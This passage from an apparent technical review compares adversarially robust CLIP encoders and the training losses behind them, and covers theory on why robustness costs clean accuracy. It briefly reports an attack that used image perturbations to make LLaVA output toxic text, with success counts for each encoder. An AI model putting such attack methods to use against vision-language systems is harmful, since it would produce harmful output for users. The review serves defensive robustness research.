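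Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's clean scores to its explicit alignment with the original CLIP encoder, and argue that this alignment also limits its robustness. Sim-CLIP, whose target can move, leads by 2 to 4 points on attacked VQAv2, VizWiz and OKVQA, which fits this view. But FARE stayed slightly ahead on the other three datasets at 4/255, so a movable target can't be a general advantage under attack. The explanation is also untested, because the two encoders differ in several other ways.

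Neither encoder is clearly better in other tests. In one, an attacker used perturbations of up to 128/255 to make LLaVA produce toxic text, and succeeded 299 times out of 1,200 with FARE and 422 times with Sim-CLIP. When Malik and colleagues applied ordinary corruptions such as blur, snow and noise at increasing severity, Sim-CLIP's caption scores fell by a slightly smaller percentage than FARE's for 14 of 15 types. These percentages are relative to each encoder's own score at the mildest level, so they don't mean that Sim-CLIP's captions were better.

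### Scores under weak and strong attacks

Scores under attack vary between the papers even more than clean scores do. For a FARE encoder trained and attacked at 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues report a COCO caption score of 53.6 with LLaVA. Hossain and Imteaj report 105.2 for the same method, dataset and perturbation budget.

The most likely reason is the strength of the attack. Hossain and Imteaj used a single run of APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, for 100 iterations at single precision (32-bit numbers). Schlarmann and colleagues attacked each image repeatedly:

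1. Run a cheaper half-precision attack against each of the five human captions in turn.
2. After each attack, set aside images whose caption score has already fallen below 10.
3. For the remaining images, start from the perturbation that did the most damage and continue at single precision.

They compared this sequence with the older single attack, using OpenFlamingo, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 and 200 COCO images. The single attack left caption scores of 67.9 at 2/255 and 55.6 at 4/255. The sequence lowered them to 30.4 and 21.7, and took 40 minutes on average instead of just over five hours. For the same model and encoder, Hossain and Imteaj report scores of 67.9 and 56.1, nearly the same as those under the single attack.

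Malik and colleagues' results show a similar effect with LLaVA. A single half-precision attack left the FARE encoder at 61.1 on COCO at 4/255, while a stronger sequence of attacks lowered it to 35.1. The scores in the Sim-CLIP paper are therefore best read as robustness to a weak attack. The ranking could still be right, since Hossain and Imteaj attacked both encoders in the same way. But Sim-CLIP's 6.8-point lead over FARE on COCO at 4/255 became a 0.6-point deficit in the independent test.

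Sim-CLIP compares better with FARE under targeted attacks, which try to make the model output a chosen sentence. Hossain and Imteaj used five target sentences and 20 images for each. At 4/255, the attack never succeeded against either encoder trained at that budget, and the captions scored 84.7 with Sim-CLIP and 75.3 with FARE. Malik and colleagues, with three targets and 25 images each, found almost no difference at this budget (84.5 and 84.1). At 8/255, the attack succeeded in 2 of 75 attempts against Sim-CLIP and 9 of 75 against FARE, and the captions scored 71.7 with Sim-CLIP and 53.9 with FARE. These samples are small, but the team that found the advantage at 8/255 had no stake in Sim-CLIP.

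The results in the two original papers agree most closely on zero-shot classification. Hossain and Imteaj's figures for FARE under attack at 4/255 are within 1.2 points of those from Schlarmann and colleagues on each of the six datasets the papers share. On those datasets, Sim-CLIP averages 24.4% at 4/255 and FARE averages 24.0%, with FARE ahead on two. At 2/255, Sim-CLIP averages 38.3% and FARE 36.4%. These differences are small, even though classification uses only the angle and should therefore give a loss based on angle its clearest advantage.

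### The experiment that would isolate the loss

Testing the claim about squared distance would require training an encoder with the frozen target and a cosine loss, the combination in the top right of the table of targets. Everything else should match FARE, including the training images, the attack and the number of updates. Matching the number of updates matters because Sim-CLIP used batches of 64 images and FARE used 128, so Sim-CLIP made twice as many updates over the same two epochs. The learning rate, however, would need separate tuning for each loss, since squared distances between long vectors are much larger than differences in cosine.

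The explanations imply different results. If squared distance discards meaning, the new encoder should beat FARE on clean images in both classification and captioning. If Schlarmann and colleagues are right about length, it should match FARE in classification, which ignores length, but do worse with LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. If the choice of distance hardly matters, as was the case with the ℓ1 norm, it should match FARE on both. Training a fourth encoder with squared distance and a moving target would show how much of Sim-CLIP's behaviour comes from the target.

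Neither paper's main results include these two encoders. The closest published experiment is the comparison with the ℓ1 norm, but both losses in that comparison penalise differences in length.

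## Using text as the training signal

Unlike FARE and Sim-CLIP, a text-supervised objective specifies which parts of an embedding matter, by comparing the perturbed image with text that describes it. If robust encoders lose semantic information because their loss functions don't reward preserving it, text supervision should fix the problem. In practice, the result depends on how much of each image the text describes.

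### TeCoA and its thousand prompts

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet. The text encoder stays frozen and turns each of the 1,000 class names into a prompt embedding, such as the one for "A photo of a dog". Projected gradient descent then looks for the perturbed image z that is hardest to match to its own prompt, and training updates the weights to improve the match. The loss is the text-supervised objective L_text defined earlier, at its highest within the perturbation budget:

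$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{text}}(z)$$

Mao and colleagues report that this raised robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

For a given label, the loss depends only on the direction of the image's embedding, so all pictures of cats have the same lowest-loss direction, whatever else they show. Suppose the cat prompt has the embedding (1, 0) and the dog prompt (−1, 0). A cat on a sofa has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a cat on grass (0.6, −0.8), so the second number represents the setting. With the scaling constant τ set to 1, each picture has a loss of 0.26. If training moves both embeddings to (1, 0), the loss falls to 0.13, but the embeddings no longer distinguish the sofa from the grass. FARE would penalise the same move by 0.8 per picture, the squared distance between the old and new embeddings.

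TeCoA's loss uses text prompts that name an image's content and compares no pixels, yet it still rewards the encoder for discarding everything about a cat image except its class. A small temperature τ weakens this pressure once the correct prompt scores well above the others, but the attack keeps reducing that margin. Training is also short and starts from CLIP's weights, so in practice it ends well before the encoder gives all cats the same embedding.

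Schlarmann and colleagues criticize TeCoA's loss for using a fixed set of prompts and ignoring how training changes an image's similarity to any other text. They blame this for TeCoA's drop in accuracy on categories outside ImageNet, and see no easy fix. They also object that the length of the embedding can drift, but this doesn't apply to zero-shot classification, so it can't explain the lost accuracy there.

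Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, measured this kind of narrowing without any attack. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 encoder on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, but the average over 14 other datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5%, and accuracy on photographs of food fell from 83.8% to 78.0%. Fine-tuning on the same number of image-text pairs from the web left the average at 62.1%.

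### Several descriptions for each class

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, argue that a single prompt also produces weak training attacks. They perturbed pictures of six kinds of animal to make them less similar to the standard prompt, which worked for every picture. But similarity to descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill", fell for only 64.8% of the pictures. When they compared such descriptions with crops of each picture, similarity fell for only 28.6%. This result is weaker evidence about text, because cropping may itself disrupt the perturbation.

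Their method, SAFT, works as follows:

1. Ask a language model what each class looks like.
2. Keep the five descriptions whose text embeddings are closest to that of the class name, to filter out false or irrelevant ones.
3. Perturb each picture to lower its average similarity to the descriptions of its class.
4. Update the image encoder to raise that average.

SAFT-L uses a language model alone. SAFT-M also shows GPT-4o-mini, a model that accepts images, five pictures of each class. With M descriptions of class y, the loss is:

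$$L_{\text{SAFT}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(\phi(z), \psi(t_y^{(m)})\big)$$

This average is less rich than it looks. If u is the image embedding and t₁ to t_M are the text embeddings, all scaled to length 1, then:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} u \cdot t_m = u \cdot \bar{t}, \qquad \bar{t} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} t_m$$

Five descriptions therefore act as one target, their average. It may be a better target than the standard prompt, but every picture of a class still shares it, so training still pushes the cat on the sofa and the cat on grass toward the same embedding.

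In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues built SAFT on the loss of TGA-ZSR, so they used more than this formula. TGA-ZSR extends TeCoA by also keeping the image areas most relevant to the class name similar to those in the original CLIP. They compared SAFT with TGA-ZSR, TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT, which adds to TeCoA a penalty for changing an image's pattern of similarities to the prompts. They trained all of these ViT-B/32 encoders at 1/255, first on Tiny-ImageNet and then on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy (%) on 15 datasets outside the training set, 14 of which are the same for both training sets. The attack was 100 steps of projected gradient descent at 1/255.

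| Method | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.7 | 6.6 | 62.5 | 7.9 |
| TeCoA | 43.1 | 26.0 | 53.6 | 31.3 |
| FARE | 58.7 | 17.9 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.4 | 27.5 | 55.0 | 32.8 |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6 | 31.5 | 62.4 | 29.0 |
| SAFT-L | 55.3 | 35.4 | 63.1 | 30.8 |
| SAFT-M | 56.0 | 33.8 | 63.7 | 31.7 |

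Comparing SAFT-L with TGA-ZSR shows the effect of the descriptions, since the rest of the loss is the same. The descriptions added 0.7 points of clean accuracy with either training set, and 3.9 or 1.9 points of robust accuracy, depending on the set. Training on ImageNet instead of Tiny-ImageNet raised clean accuracy far more, by 7.9 points for SAFT-L and 10.5 for TeCoA. The amount of training was similar, at ten passes through Tiny-ImageNet's 100,000 images or one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million, but ImageNet has five times as many categories and much sharper pictures.

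FARE's clean accuracy hardly changed between the two training sets, but its robust accuracy rose by 13 points. Its target comes from the original encoder, so a short list of categories can't narrow it in the same way. Even ordinary fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, without any attack, left clean accuracy six points below FARE's. The ordinarily fine-tuned encoder scored 47.1% on photographs of food, while Xing and colleagues measured 83.8% for the original encoder of the same size.

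SAFT's advantage in robustness is less secure. When the methods were trained on ImageNet, PMG-AFT was the most robust. With Tiny-ImageNet, SAFT-L's lead over TGA-ZSR shrank to 1.2 points under AutoAttack (30.1% against 28.9%). When Xing and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet, it scored 37.9% under ten steps of projected gradient descent but 0.07% under AutoAttack. A gap that wide usually means misleading gradients made the weaker attack fail. The different training set seems unlikely to explain the difference between 28.9% and 0.07%. SAFT shares TGA-ZSR's loss, so SAFT's robustness scores need an independent test.

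The two teams also report different clean accuracy for TGA-ZSR after training on ImageNet, for example 88.3% on CIFAR-10 in one paper and 77.2% in the other. Zhang and colleagues trained for one epoch, while Xing and colleagues continued until robustness stopped improving, which may explain part of the gap.

A further experiment casts doubt on the explanation that richer text makes the encoder more robust. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of descriptions and averaged the results over four datasets. Robust accuracy was 50.3% with one description, 43.9% with three, 45.4% with four, 53.2% with five and 48.6% with six. Clean accuracy stayed between 76.6% and 77.8% for any number from one to ten. Richer meaning can't easily explain why robust accuracy made a nearly eight-point jump with the fifth description and fell with the sixth. Zhang and colleagues chose to use five descriptions based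 on datasets that count towards SAFT's final scores.

The other experiment changed the wording of the prompts at test time. If training on one prompt made an encoder robust only with that wording, TGA-ZSR should have done much worse with new wordings. Its average robust accuracy on three datasets was 46.8% with the training prompt and 43.6% to 46.8% with twelve others, including "a tattoo of the …". SAFT-L was 6.4 points ahead with the training prompt and 4.8 to 7.0 points ahead with the others. The descriptions seem to help about equally with any wording, so they probably don't work by making the encoder less dependent on a single prompt.

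### A different text for every picture

A caption belongs to one picture, not to a whole class. AdvFLYP, the method that Xing and colleagues propose, uses captions and otherwise follows CLIP's original training as closely as it can. CLIP's training data isn't public, so they collected a million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public list of web images with their accompanying text. For a batch of N = 256 pairs, the loss is:

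$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\Big(\log\sum_{j} e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau} + \log\sum_{j} e^{(s_{ji}-s_{ii})/\tau}\Big)$$

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between perturbed image i and text j. The first term is low when each image is much closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and the second is low when each text is much closer to its own image than to the other images. The attack perturbs all 256 images together to raise this loss, in two steps with a budget of 1/255. If the cat on the sofa and the cat on grass appear in the same batch with accurate captions, merging their embeddings now raises the loss, because a single embedding can't be closer to each caption than to the other.

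On 14 datasets, AdvFLYP averaged 54.3% on clean images and 34.9% under AutoAttack at 1/255. TeCoA, trained on ImageNet, averaged 51.4% and 32.2%, and PMG-AFT averaged 54.3% and 33.9%. FARE had the highest clean accuracy of the four (59.5%) but scored only 21.0% under attack, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better at equal robustness. In the ImageNet tests by Zhang and colleagues, where FARE and TeCoA were about equally robust, FARE was 4.7 points ahead on clean images. All of these encoders resist only very small perturbations, and none scored above 4.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

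### Separating the loss from the data

AdvFLYP changes the loss, the texts and the images at once. Xing and colleagues also trained several encoders with fewer of these changes. Some were trained with two penalties, one limiting changes in an image's similarities to texts and the other limiting how far its embedding moves.

| Images and texts | Loss | Penalties | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) |
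|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class names | TeCoA | None | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet, class names | Contrastive | None | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Web pairs | Contrastive | None | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| ImageNet, class names | TeCoA | Both | 54.2 | 33.9 |
| ImageNet, generated captions | Contrastive | Both | Not reported | 36.9 |
| Web pairs | Contrastive | Both | 55.8 | 37.7 |

When the texts were class names, switching to the contrastive loss gained 0.3 points on clean images and lost 0.9 under attack. This may be because the loss penalises the encoder for matching a picture to any other text in the batch, even one identical to the picture's own. In a batch of 256 pictures drawn from 1,000 equally common classes, about 33 pairs share a class on average.

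Captions made more difference. Xing and colleagues had a vision-language model describe every ImageNet picture in up to 50 words and trained on the results. With both penalties, robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher than with class names and TeCoA's loss. Replacing the captioned ImageNet pictures with web pairs added only 0.8 points. Captions therefore account for about four-fifths of the total gain, although Xing and colleagues call their benefit limited. The contrastive loss did not help with class names, so the gain from captions probably comes from the more specific text, either alone or combined with a loss that can use it.

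Compared with captioned ImageNet, the web images raised robust accuracy on car models from 19.3% to 24.6% and on scenes from 29.0% to 34.4%, but lowered it on pet breeds from 65.0% to 59.9%. The amount of data matters too. With 100,000 web pairs instead of a million, AdvFLYP with both penalties scored 53.7% on clean images and 31.8% under AutoAttack, which made it slightly less robust than plain TeCoA trained on all of ImageNet.

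Without a clean accuracy score for captioned ImageNet, it is unclear whether AdvFLYP's extra clean accuracy comes from captions or from more varied images. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) had already combined a training attack guided by generated captions with an objective that needs no text in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. They concluded that TeCoA overfits to the class prompts at the expense of other information in the image, and they reported gains in both clean and robust accuracy.

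More varied training data doesn't prevent all narrowing. On clean ImageNet pictures, PMG-AFT scored 61.7%, compared with 59.8% for the original encoder and 52.4% for AdvFLYP with both penalties. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the original encoder scored 33.3%, PMG-AFT 21.5% and AdvFLYP 22.4%. Both fine-tuned encoders lost about a third of the original's accuracy on ObjectNet, so ImageNet's class prompts can't be the main reason for the drop.

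### Preserving similarities or positions

Comparing the two penalties can also show what a text-supervised loss leaves unconstrained. One preserves relations between embeddings. It turns a perturbed image's similarities to all the texts in use into probabilities, and penalises differences from the probabilities that the original encoder gives for the same image and those that the trained encoder gives for the clean image. The embedding may move as long as these probabilities stay the same. The other penalty constrains the embedding itself. It scales embeddings to length 1 and measures the Euclidean distance from the perturbed image's embedding to the original encoder's embedding of the same image and to the trained encoder's embedding of the clean image.

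| Penalty | TeCoA, clean (%) | TeCoA, AutoAttack (%) | AdvFLYP, clean (%) | AdvFLYP, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 32.2 | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| Similarities to texts | 54.3 | 33.9 | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| Position of the embedding | 52.3 | 32.9 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Both | 54.2 | 33.9 | 55.8 | 37.7 |

Preserving similarities helped TeCoA on clean images but slightly hurt AdvFLYP. Preserving position raised AdvFLYP's clean accuracy by 3.2 points without reducing robustness, the largest clean-accuracy gain from any single penalty. Xing and colleagues suggest that attacks on noisy web pairs distort embeddings more than attacks on class labels do, so AdvFLYP benefits more from limiting how far embeddings move.

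This result counts against the claim that embedding distance discards meaning, because adding an embedding distance to a caption-based loss improved classification of clean images. However, this distance differs slightly from FARE's. The embeddings are scaled, which removes differences in their length, and one of the two targets is the original encoder's output for the perturbed image, whereas FARE uses its output for the clean image.

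*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also aims to preserve CLIP's relations between images and texts, and uses the frozen text encoder's responses to guide training. It reports state-of-the-art clean and robust results in classification and retrieval (finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption).

These methods seem to depend partly on keeping the text encoder frozen. When Xing and colleagues trained it along with the image encoder, the clean accuracy of AdvFLYP with both penalties fell from 55.8% to 53.8%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.7% to 33.9%. They suspect that training distorted the text embeddings unnecessarily, since the attack changes only the images. Fixed text embeddings give the image encoder a stable target, much as the frozen reference encoder does in FARE.

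Even the AdvFLYP encoder with the best clean accuracy, 57.5%, was 4.5 points below the original CLIP. Ordinary fine-tuning on web image-text pairs had not reduced clean accuracy, though it used fewer pairs and a lower learning rate. Both runs used the same kind of images and texts, so the most likely cause of the remaining drop is the adversarial training itself.

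## What the robustness requirement removes under any loss

FARE, Sim-CLIP, TeCoA and AdvFLYP use different losses, yet encoders trained with any of them do worse than the original CLIP on most independent tests with clean images. All four methods require that small pixel changes have little effect on the result. An encoder that meets this requirement can't use information that exists only in small pixel differences, because it would have to react to them. If this is why robust encoders lose detail, the damage should depend mainly on the perturbation budget, and much less on whether the loss squares the distance between embeddings.

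### A faint signal across many pixels

Suppose two kinds of picture differ only in a faint pattern across 1,000 pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pattern raises each of these pixel values by 0.01 in the first kind and lowers it by 0.01 in the second. Each value also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

A classifier that uses only one pixel is right about 54% of the time. Averaging all 1,000 pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1/√1000, or about 0.0032. The pattern's shift of 0.01 is then more than three standard deviations, so a classifier that uses the average is right on about 99.9% of pictures.

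An attacker with a budget of 4/255, about 0.0157, can lower every value in a picture of the first kind by that amount. The average shift then goes from +0.01 to −0.0057, and accuracy falls to about 4%. With a budget of 2/255, an average shift of +0.0022 remains and accuracy is about 75%.

At 4/255, an attacker can move every value by exactly 0.01 towards the middle. This removes the only difference between the two kinds, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

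The example simplifies a model from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their version, each picture also has one strong feature, which indicates the right class with probability p and is too large for the attacker to change. They proved that if the budget is at least twice the faint shift (0.02 in the example, or just over 5/255), every classifier satisfies:

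$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error rate}$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99% of clean images is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. If it is right on 96% of clean images, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right on 95% of both clean and attacked images.

The proof depends on pictures in which the strong feature and the faint pattern disagree. In clean data, they disagree mostly because the strong feature is wrong, so a very accurate classifier must rely on the pattern. The attacker reverses the pattern in every picture. A picture whose strong feature was right then looks exactly like a clean picture of the other class whose strong feature was wrong, so a classifier that labels the clean picture correctly must mislabel the attacked one. These attacked pictures are 19 times as common as the clean ones they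 resemble (95% against 5%), which gives the factor p/(1 − p).

The theorem applies to any classifier, including any image encoder with any system on top, regardless of the training loss. But it assumes that the useful information is faint, and whether this is true of photographs is an empirical question.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small experiment with handwritten fives and sevens. An ordinary linear classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the digit, while an adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain level of correlation. They also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full datasets.

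Ordinary classifiers show a related trade-off. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet models and finds that smaller perturbations are enough to fool the more accurate ones. It suggests that telling dog breeds apart, for example, requires sensitivity to small differences, which an attacker can also exploit.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into general definitions. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

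$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. In the example, the average of the 1,000 pixels is robust at 2/255 and non-robust at 4/255. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget as well as the image, and a larger budget can make a robust feature non-robust but not the reverse.

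To test whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that turns each class into the next one on the list.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to the new class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the new class, and train a second classifier on the results.

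A picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "cat". The second classifier was then tested on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had a maximum Euclidean length of 0.5, or about 2/255 per value if spread evenly. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
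|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random new class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, next class on the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The result in the bottom row is the most convincing. A classifier that learned from the visible content of those images would label every dog as the next class, and would get almost every test image wrong. The actual classifier reached 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, so it learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned also works on unaltered photographs. Non-robust features therefore contain information about what a photograph shows. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss them because human vision is less acute, or because people can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

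Two replies limit this conclusion. Gabriel Goh calculated that some visible information leaks into the set with random labels, since perturbing an image towards "cat" can make it very slightly more cat-like. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but say the resulting accuracy is small. Leakage also can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where the visible content points to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations from which a classifier can't learn anything useful, so not every successful attack exploits a real feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

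A second experiment removed non-robust features from the training images. For each CIFAR-10 image, Ilyas and colleagues altered another image, chosen at random, until an adversarially trained network gave both nearly the same embedding. The altered image should contain the features that the robust network uses, while any others come from the unrelated starting image. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images without adversarial training, and repeated the whole process with a non-adversarially trained network in place of the robust one as a control.

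| Training images | Type of training | Clean (%) | Attacked, length 0.25 (%) | Attacked, length 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Rebuilt with robust network | Ordinary | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Rebuilt with ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images made the new classifier moderately robust, although its training involved no attack. This supports the view that robustness depends on which features a network uses. But the experiment isn't good evidence that robustness lowers clean accuracy, because the control's accuracy also fell, to 87.7%. Most of the new classifier's drop from 95.3% to 85.4% probably comes from rebuilding the images.

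Adversarial training need not remove a non-robust feature completely. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes that follow normal distributions, with an attacker who can change the input by a limited Euclidean length. An ordinary classifier weights each direction by the difference between the classes divided by the variance v. Robust training replaces v with a larger value:

$$v_{\text{robust}} = \frac{v}{2} + c + \sqrt{cv + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

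Here c grows with the budget. Suppose the classes differ by the same amount in two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives the second direction 100 times the weight of the first. With c = 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the ratio of the weights falls to about 9. The robust classifier still uses the second direction, but treats it as much noisier than it is.

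### The same threshold in an embedding

A similar limit applies to embedding matching, as the example with indoor-outdoor and cat-dog directions showed. There, the encoder could only keep a feature or drop it. The following model, which is also only an illustration, lets it shrink a feature partly. One coordinate of the reference embedding takes the value +s for half of the images and −s for the rest. An attacker can shift it by up to k in either direction. The trained encoder can only rescale the coordinate by a factor a, from 0 (erase it) to 1 (keep it whole), and rescaling shrinks the attacker's shift too. The worst-case squared error is:

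$$\big((1-a)s + ak\big)^2$$

The first term in the brackets is the error from shrinking the coordinate, and the second is what remains of the attack. Their sum, s + a(k − s), is linear in a, so partial shrinking never gives a lower error than the better of keeping the coordinate whole (a = 1) and erasing it (a = 0). The error is lowest if the encoder keeps the coordinate when k is below s and erases it when k is above s.

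Squaring the error doesn't change this choice, because the error and its square are lowest at the same value of a. This is consistent with the nearly identical accuracy of the FARE encoders trained with squared and absolute differences. Comparing angles or text wouldn't make the coordinate reliable either, because when k is above s, the attacker can move both groups of images to zero. The coordinate is then the same for both groups, whichever loss is used.

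The exact form of the loss matters more if the coordinate varies continuously. If its values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, absolute error still switches abruptly from keeping the coordinate to erasing it, at k ≈ 0.80. Squared error preserves slightly more. It keeps the coordinate whole up to the same point but then shrinks it gradually, halving it at k = 1 and erasing it only at k ≈ 1.25.

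The weight the loss gives to clean images also matters. With s = 1 and k = 1.5, the squared error on attacked images alone is lowest when the coordinate is erased. Adding the squared error on clean images with equal weight moves the minimum to a = 0.4. This may partly explain why LORE, which limits how far clean embeddings can drift, preserved more clean accuracy than FARE's loss alone.

The model leaves out the fact that a real perturbation moves all the coordinates at once. The change that shifts one coordinate furthest may barely affect another, so an attacker usually can't reach the maximum shift in every coordinate. The model also omits correlations between coordinates, which let an encoder infer part of one from the others. Most importantly, k is fixed in the model, whereas a real encoder can reduce it by learning a more robust version of the feature, such as a cat's outline instead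 of its fur texture.

### Detail that a small perturbation can't hide

The robustness requirement can't explain every loss of detail, because much fine detail has high contrast. A black letter on a white sign differs from its background by most of the range from 0 to 255. A perturbation of 4/255 can't turn a 7 into a 1, and a person can still read the sign in the attacked image. The information an encoder needs to read the sign is therefore still there at this budget. If a robust encoder can't read it, training either didn't produce a robust way to do so or never rewarded one.

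Tsipras and colleagues considered a similar objection, that people seem to be both accurate and robust. They replied that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. They also noted that a model can depend on such features even if a more robust solution exists. Ilyas and colleagues describe such a case, in which ordinary training finds an accurate but brittle classifier and adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust.

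If a small perturbation can remove information from the image itself, no training objective can make the encoder recover it reliably under attack. If the information is still visible in the attacked image, the training data, the network's capacity and the objective can all affect whether the encoder keeps it. FARE and Sim-CLIP fine-tune for only two epochs on ImageNet, which may be too little to replace fragile ways of reading small text with more robust ones.

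### Recovering an image from its embedding

If adversarial training mainly preserved pixel-level detail, images with similar embeddings should have similar pixels but not necessarily show similar objects. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested what images with similar embeddings have in common. They started with a source image, such as a fish, and a target image, such as a dog, and took each image's embedding from the layer just before the final classification. They then used gradient descent to change the source's pixels to minimise the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings.

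With an ordinary ResNet-50, the embeddings became nearly identical, but the altered image often still looked like the source. With an adversarially trained one, the altered image came to resemble the target, showing the same main objects and shapes without being an exact copy. This also worked when the process started from random noise, and for targets from categories absent from the training data.

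Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much the source image could change. Small pixel changes still brought the ordinary network's embedding of the source close to that of the target, but with the robust network this required a limit far larger than the budget used in training. They mostly present these results as pictures, so it is hard to say how much detail the recovered images contain.

The experiment measured Euclidean distance between embeddings, the same kind of distance that FARE uses. When the encoder was robust, reducing that distance produced recognisable objects, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such a distance inherently favours pixel detail. The robust network was easier to invert but less accurate on clean ImageNet photographs, at 57.9% against 76.1% for the ordinary network. Under attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 3, the robust network's accuracy was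 35.2% and the ordinary network's was 0.1%.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found the same contrast with CLIP. They adjusted a plain grey image to increase the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a photograph. This produced only noise when they used the original CLIP encoder, but a picture with the right content when they used a FARE encoder.

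### Reusing robust features for new tasks

Embeddings that look more meaningful may also be more useful for tasks the encoder was not trained on. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 12 classification datasets in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They trained ordinary and robust ImageNet classifiers, froze them, and fitted a new linear classifier to their embeddings for each dataset. They used separate training runs to choose the best architecture for both kinds and the best robustness level for the robust ones.

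| Dataset | Robust, frozen (%) | Ordinary, frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 60.1 |
| Aircraft models | 44.2 | 38.5 |
| Car models | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Food | 69.3 | 65.7 |
| Pet breeds | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 73.6 | 68.5 |

The robust encoders matched or beat the ordinary ones on every dataset. Without CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average gain shrinks from 5.1 points to 2.7. When Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network for each dataset, the average gain was only 0.8 points. Robust networks also did better as starting points for systems that locate objects in photographs. Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions about transfer in a separate study at about the same time.

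The best budget was a Euclidean length of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but around a tenth of these values tended to work better for the other ten datasets. A length of 3 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image changes each channel value by about 2/255, and a length of 0.3 changes it by about 0.2/255. The budget of 4/255 common for CLIP encoders is about 20 times the smaller change. This comparison is rough, because an attacker with a limit on Euclidean length can concentrate the change in a few pixels, but it suggests that the gains on detailed images came from far weaker robustness requirements than FARE imposes.

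Salman and colleagues suspected that fine detail explains the difference. They illustrate this with a dataset whose two classes differ in a single pixel, by an amount d. An ordinary encoder can separate the classes however small d is, but an encoder that ignores changes up to ε can't if d is below ε. This is the same kind of threshold as the one between s and k.

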